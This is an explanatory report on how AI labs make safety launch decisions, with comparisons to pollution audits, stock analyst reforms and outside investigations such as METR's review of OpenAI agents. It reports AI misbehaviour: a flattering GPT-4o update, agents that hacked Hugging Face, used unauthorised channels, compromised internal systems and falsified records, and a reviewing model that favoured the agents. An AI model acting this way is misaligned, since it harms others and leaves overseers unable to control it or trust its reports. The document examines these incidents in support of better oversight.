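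OpenAI may also have rushed the update. Days before the company withdrew it, an employee wrote on X that OpenAI had never shipped an update to its main 4o line so quickly.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the testers softened their views to help the launch. They reported what they noticed, and the decision-makers concluded that it did not outweigh the numbers. More objective testers would not have changed the result, but a rule letting them hold the update until someone had investigated might have.

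OpenAI's process for severe risks might not have helped either, because flattery is not one of the three dangers the Preparedness Framework covers. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: ten days

In February 2025, five members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team received results from a controlled trial suggesting that the company's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could help terrorists make biological weapons. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site retelling a TIME investigation, the five studied the data for hours and still weren't sure the model was safe. Anthropic held the model back for ten days and then released it.

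Anthropic probably describes the same trial in its account of its biology research. It reported that novices with access to its latest model did somewhat better at planning a weapon than those without, but even the best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. Outside experts who tested the model disagreed about how much it had improved.

This is decent evidence that an ambiguous finding could delay a launch at Anthropic. Ten days is a significant delay, about a tenth of the usual gap between Anthropic's models. But the finding turned out to be acceptable to Anthropic, so the episode doesn't show what the company would have done if the extra analysis had made the result look worse.

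Three months later Anthropic faced a stronger result. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Kaplan said that novices in trials with Claude Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than with Google search or earlier models. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. This is a more encouraging precedent than the ten-day delay, because the company accepted a lasting burden while the evidence was still uncertain. It also suggests that a safety finding usually changes the conditions of a lab's release rather than whether the release happens. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in 2026 was a rarer outcome.

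### Why these cases cannot give a rate

None of the three labs publishes a count of all its serious safety concerns, including those that changed nothing, so outsiders can't calculate how often such a concern delays a launch.

Suppose testers at each of two labs raise ten serious concerns, each about a different launch. One lab delays eight of the launches and the other delays two. If each lab tells reporters about two delays, they look equally careful, even though one acted on four times as many concerns.

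Most known cases come from the labs themselves. Anthropic had good reason to be happy with a story about its researchers working for hours, possibly through the night. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o was less flattering, but by then millions of people could see the fault. The public is much less likely to hear about a bad decision whose effects nobody notices. For example, users would have no reason to complain if a model gave a would-be weapon maker slightly more help than its testers had thought acceptable.

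Even with a complete list of the concerns raised, someone would have to decide whether a tester's remark that a model felt slightly off counts as a serious concern, and whether a ten-day delay counts as acting on it. The list would also miss concerns that researchers kept to themselves because they expected to lose the argument.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess catastrophic risks and find ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July (cited in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

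The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and hacking. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the Preparedness team for about five months, had moved to studying AI that improves itself. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

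On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson denied the main claim, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web noted that the division of work by subject was undisputed, and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

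The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams already shared the preparedness work, so the earlier arrangement was less tidy than the headlines implied. The framework gives the recommendation to the SAG and the release decision to the chief executive, so the change did not formally affect who decides, but it could affect the evidence that reaches them.

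OpenAI's earlier merger of safety with research may matter more. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company put both under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes his replacement as an executive in charge of both. If Jain reports to that executive, someone responsible for producing better models also supervises the people who judge their dangers.

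Events in August 2026 count against the simplest criticism, that OpenAI had stopped caring about such dangers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on August 7 that the company was pausing some work and slowing development of its next model, Astra. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as preliminary and also cited the break-in at Hugging Face.

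The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed down before it was sure the model was Critical, which was earlier than the text strictly required. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision, so it is unclear whether the reorganised safety staff pushed for it. OpenAI had released Astra by October.

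### Spreading safety staff out or keeping them together

A reasonable argument for dividing up a central safety team is that its assessments can go unread while engineers elsewhere make the real choices. The Next Web notes that many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason. A biologist who works beside the people training a model can object to a plan in its first week, when it is easy to change.

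The main drawback is that nobody may assess the risks together. Dangers can combine, as OpenAI acknowledges in its framework. A model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for long periods might get around the controls that the company uses to track every other risk. A hacking specialist and an autonomy specialist could each judge the risk in their own area acceptable. The escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in involved this kind of combined danger.

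Safety staff who join a product team also work to its deadlines and make friends there, and its chief's priorities may sway them, as happened with the internal auditors. A separate team is also easier to hold responsible, because regulators and colleagues would know whom to ask if a model it approved turned out to be dangerous.

A lab can combine arrangements, with specialists working among the engineers, a head of safety outside the product teams setting their pay, and a small central group putting their findings together. OpenAI's statement that the research leaders report to Jain is compatible with this, but it did not cover pay or promotion. Those details would be better evidence about the specialists' independence than whether the company still uses the name Preparedness.

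### Weaker promises to pause

Safety frameworks once seemed to provide a safeguard even if nobody inside a lab would say no, because the lab had promised in advance to stop. In the best-known example, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless it had protections that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, sets out two reasons the company gave. One was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, which is also its argument for staying at the frontier.

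The other reason, which bears directly on safety teams' judgment, is that crossing a threshold could force the company to halt. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

Labs rarely acknowledge this pressure so plainly, and this fits the evidence from auditing. But removing the consequence is an odd remedy if the consequence was the reason for measuring the danger. Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let someone outside the company judge whether a model had crossed the threshold, though it maintains that no well-established organisations do such reviews.

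Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. By its second version, the policy included a footnote that let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a gloomy Risk Report. They also criticised Anthropic for letting people think the commitment was binding.

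Anthropic now commits to delay in narrower circumstances. If it has a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections and its own are worse. Because several labs are close together and secretive about their unreleased models, Anthropic may rarely be sure that either condition applies. In April it added that it might also pause in other cases, but it did not commit to doing so.

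The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

OpenAI's version has more conditions than the Institute's summary suggests. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its requirements, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

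By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they supported being able to slow down or pause. The Institute pointed out that they wanted other leading developers, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Until such an agreement exists, a safety team that wants to stop a launch has to persuade its own executives or directors. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic require board approval for any model above a certain level of ability, which they thought would be a small burden. Version 3.4 still requires that approval only when the company relies on the comparison with its rivals.

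## Separation, outside review and disclosure: which repairs work

Companies and regulators can make a safety judgment more trustworthy by changing who picks the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see and who controls publication. Most proposals for AI labs change one or two of these and leave the lab in control of the rest. Other industries have tried similar changes, and researchers have tested one set of them in a large randomised trial.

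### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have a yearly outside audit. Originally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution on three visits and sent the readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

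*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, about half of them, chosen at random, had to follow new rules:

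- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

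The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of these factories, without having told the auditors that this could happen.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones.

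Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the factories under the new rules. The same firms told the truth more often when they had a financial reason to, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut. The evidence is clear for water pollution, but the fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also account for part of the average difference.

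The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the drop in pollution, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or electricity at least once to about one in ten of the factories. Accurate reports would probably have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

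The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that each change depends on the others. A factory could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and if factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business.

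### What happened after the trial

The regulator's leadership approved the reform in 2012 but needed a court's permission, which came in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator had not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019. Officials were looking over the audit reports themselves. None of them explained the delay, and 3ie suggested that it might be due to a shortage of staff or money, or to the influence of existing auditors.

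Gujarat has therefore adopted the cheaper parts of the package statewide, without the part that catches false readings. The trial doesn't show that this version works, and the researchers' reasoning gives grounds for doubt. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, looked into the model and kept their old rules.

A regulator could apply the full Gujarat package to AI by charging the labs a levy and using the money to pay evaluators it assigns. This would require enough evaluators to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but far fewer organisations can test whether a leading AI model could help with biological weapons.

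Back-checks would also be harder. If two people measure soot from the same chimney a few days apart and get very different answers, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied, but two honest teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A second team could still rerun a lab's tests to check the scores, and read a sample of the model's answers to check that the lab graded them fairly. People could still dispute the final judgment, but it would be harder for the lab to misreport the evidence.

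### Separating stock analysts from investment bankers

The largest attempt to separate critics from promoters took place on Wall Street. Stock analysts advise investors to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. Many work for firms whose investment bankers earn fees from the same companies, for example by selling the companies' new shares to investors. A company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst has recently told investors to sell its shares.

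GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, says regulators alleged that analysts helped to win banking clients and market their deals, that bankers evaluated the analysts, and that analysts' pay depended partly on how much they helped the bankers. The analysts had a dual role because they publicised deals in companies they were supposed to judge.

Ten firms settled with federal and state authorities in April 2003, and two more did so in 2004. They paid over $1.4 billion in total and agreed to separate the two jobs:

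- Analysts and bankers had to work in physically separate departments, with limits on when they could talk to each other.
- Firms could not base analysts' pay on banking revenue or on bankers' opinions of them.
- Bankers could not influence which companies the analysts covered.
- Analysts could not help to win banking business.

Industry rules introduced between 2002 and 2005 imposed similar but generally looser restrictions on other firms. They also barred retaliation against analysts who published unfavourable research about a banking client.

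GAO reviewed ten studies of what happened after the new rules. Six examined whether analysts became less optimistic, and five of those found that they did. Analysts had at one point issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell recommendation, and by June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1. But the share of buy recommendations had been falling since mid-2000, almost two years before the first of the rules. Technology shares were collapsing at the time, which gave analysts good reason to become less optimistic regardless of regulation.

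*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) deals with much of this problem by comparing analysts with and without a conflict, since both groups lived through the same crash. Before the reforms, analysts were more likely to recommend buying a company's shares if their firm had recently sold some of them to investors. This difference largely disappeared afterwards, but analysts with a conflict were still less willing than others to recommend holding or selling. Separation seems to have stopped much of the undeserved praise but to have done less to encourage open criticism, which is what a lab most needs from its safety team.

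Other changes are harder to attribute to the separation. *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior* (Hovakimian and Saenyasiri, 2010) found that analysts' earnings forecasts became much less biased after the settlement. The change was similar for all analysts, though, so the scandal itself or other new rules may have contributed. Studies disagree about whether the reforms made forecasts more accurate or recommendations more profitable. A later study, described in Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, found that recommendations improved for large investors but not for ordinary ones.

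The firms could not drop the restrictions without a court's approval. According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the agency agreed in December 2025 to end the remaining terms, partly because a 2015 industry rule now covers the same conflicts. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports that the court has approved the change. The arrangement had lasted 22 years. The labs' safety frameworks have no comparable protection. Anthropic made a promise to pause and dropped it less than three years later.

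A lab could adopt several of these terms immediately. It could keep product executives out of safety researchers' pay reviews and keep the researchers out of sales meetings and launch events. Limiting conversation would do more harm, because testers learn a great deal from the engineers who built the model. Analysts could manage with less contact because they were judging other companies, whereas a safety team is judging its own employer. Even complete separation between departments would leave safety staff holding the same shares as other employees.

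### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is the easiest repair, since it changes only what the audience knows. In theory, readers who learn that an adviser has something to gain will discount the advice by the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Participants saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had examined the jars closely suggested a value. The researchers paid some advisers when the participant's guess was accurate and others when it was high. Only some of the participants whose advisers were paid for high guesses knew about that incentive.

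Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when guessers guessed high suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was secret and about $24 when the guessers knew of it. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than those who didn't know. Cain and his co-authors proposed that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may also feel that guessers who have been warned are responsible for their own mistakes.

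Estimating the value of a jar of coins is very different from writing a safety report, and the advisers had no reputation to protect. But Church and Kuang (2009) later found that disclosure reduced bias when people could also punish a misleading adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to reject it, and their advice improved.

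Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can also make people feel more pressure to follow the advice, even though they trust it less, because refusing would look like an accusation (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013). In their studies, the pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private.

Disclosure by AI labs does not meet most of the conditions under which disclosure has helped. Readers already know that a lab sells the model it is assessing, and its researchers can't easily avoid the conflict while the company pays them largely in shares. A published statement that the testers own equity would not tell readers how much to discount the report. More detail would help, such as whether the person who approved a safeguard also built it, because readers could then examine that judgment more closely.

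### Internal audit at a lab

An internal audit department would add a group with no part in building or testing models. Gomez and colleagues, who examined how labs could set one up, say it could work at three levels. It could check the model itself, for example by asking whether a test for dangerous abilities was sound. It could also check the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, or the company's governance, meaning how it makes and records decisions.

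They expect model audits to provide the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but also to cost the most and go out of date fastest. Leading developers released a major model about every 110 days, and people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance changes more slowly, and auditors need less specialised knowledge to check it.

An auditor could review a lab's last ten releases to check whether the safety advisers saw the full test results before giving their advice. She could compare drafts of the safety report to see who had softened a conclusion. She would need to determine only whether the company had followed its own rules, not whether the model was dangerous. If such an auditor had existed when OpenAI and its critics disagreed over GPT-5.3-Codex, she could have told the board that the company was relying on a disputed reading of its own framework.

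Auditors do a useful job, but WorldCom's fraud and the surveys of auditors under pressure are reasons to expect only modest results from them. A lab's auditors would probably own shares in the lab too.

Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an in-house head of audit with outside specialists. The head would have access to sensitive information and could decide which specialists needed to see it. An entirely outside team would look more independent, but giving it the same access would increase the risk of leaks. They do not fully solve the problem Schuett raised of preserving independence in fast-moving companies still run by their founders.

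Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give someone responsibility for checking whether their handling of severe risks is adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can use their own staff or outsiders for this check. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, chosen by the company, to test models for severe risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches but can't find a qualified evaluator.

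### Audits by outsiders

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. Outside auditors would check a lab's safety and security claims and examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models and makes safety decisions. Several contributors work at organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably get more work if labs accepted the idea.

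The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor mainly examines particular AI systems and relies heavily on what the company provides.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more confidential information and covers the risks of the company as a whole. The auditor depends less on the company's word.
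- Level 3 takes still less for granted, but nobody can yet carry out an audit of this kind.
- Level 4, which is also out of reach for now, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 audits for all leading developers and Level 2 audits soon for the most advanced. They openly admit that even the best audit available today could miss a lab that deliberately deceived its auditor. The levels would at least stop a company from presenting a week of limited testing as a full inspection.

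To protect auditors' independence, one proposal includes public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and standard terms that prevent labs from shopping for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The auditor's full report would go to the board and sometimes to regulators, while the public might get a summary. An "auditor of auditors" would accredit the audit firms and could withdraw their accreditation.

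The proposal's weakest point is how auditors are paid. It does not specify who should pay them, only that other ways of paying them "should also be urgently explored". In Gujarat, changing who paid auditors was part of a package that nearly eliminated false reports. Earlier safeguards, a time limit on auditors' contracts and the threat of striking them off, had failed. Standard terms and accreditation look more like those earlier safeguards. Government testers such as the AI Security Institute, which evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, avoid the problem of fees, but they still need a lab's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

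Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for external review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust now has the power to approve the reviewers. This is better than letting the chief executive choose them, because the trustees own no shares in the company. But approving reviewers is a weaker power than choosing them, because trustees who can only accept or refuse candidates may never hear about a tougher reviewer whom management would rather avoid.

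### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The fullest test so far of outside review at a lab came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on August 26.

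METR took no payment from OpenAI. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000, but could not spend that on anything else. METR therefore had little of the financial dependence that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat.

METR depended on OpenAI for access instead. The agreement covered seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13. Its agents had been communicating through unauthorised channels since May and continued to compromise its own systems after July 13, but the agreement did not cover what they did before or after those dates.

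Within those limits, METR saw a great deal. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away.

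METR's access improved because it kept pointing out gaps in what it had been given. On the first visit it had only about 285 of the agents' records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR noted in a draft that its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied many more. METR then randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages and tried to trace each one to a record it had been given. It concluded that it had records for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other investigators could easily copy this method to check how complete a company's disclosure is.

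METR had a harder problem with the analysis. The records were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that its analysis often favored the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An outside review still involves a form of self-review if the reviewer needs the lab's own model to understand the evidence.

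OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. METR could always describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

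METR acknowledges in a footnote that it needs good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and the negotiations over redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Few organisations would be so frank, but readers still face the same difficulty as the people guessing at jars of coins, because they can't tell which passages would have been harsher.

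### What METR could say about oversight

METR could say little about whether OpenAI had supervised its agents properly, because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. Independent judgments on these subjects would have been the most uncomfortable for OpenAI.

Some evidence about oversight came out anyway. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a software store that was not designed to isolate its users. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block hacking requests for the test. METR thought these filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, though it had no mandate to investigate. METR also found that about 7% of the records contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsified entries it found were small and obvious, but a company that supervises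 its agents by reading such records can't fully trust them.

In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it investigated why its safeguards had failed and brought in CrowdStrike to validate key findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it now watches its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to confirm its contents. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI and a firm it engaged to judge whether the repairs work.

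Still, METR published a detailed and embarrassing account within a month of the agreement, including the limits on its own knowledge, so its work was not a whitewash. OpenAI was not obliged to let METR investigate. But the company could decide whether to allow another such investigation, and the dismissal of METR's main contact there about a month later gave outsiders reason to wonder how welcome they still were.

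### Who controls each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Emissions at the factory | Auditors report to the regulator |
| Stock analysts after 2003 | Their firm | Their firm, with no link to banking revenue | Information on the companies they rate | Their firm, without the bankers |
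| Internal audit at a lab | Board | Lab | Potentially everything | Lab; findings go to the board |
| Proposed outside audits | Undecided, but no shopping for leniency | Undecided | Confidential records, more at higher levels | Auditor and lab, perhaps only a summary |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | Records that OpenAI supplied | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

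The Gujarat trial is the only case in which the organisation under scrutiny lost control of the choice of investigator, the payment and the report. It also has the strongest evidence of success, though the comparison is not entirely fair because nobody has run a randomised trial of the other repairs. METR's experience shows why removing the fee is not enough, because a lab that pays nothing can still reward a considerate investigator by inviting it back.

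Shortly before its agreement with OpenAI, METR had proposed a more regular process. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted to go further and give investigators the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States without letting airlines set the dates or questions or edit the report. The commenter suggested that if companies would not agree to this, the law should require it after sufficiently serious incidents.
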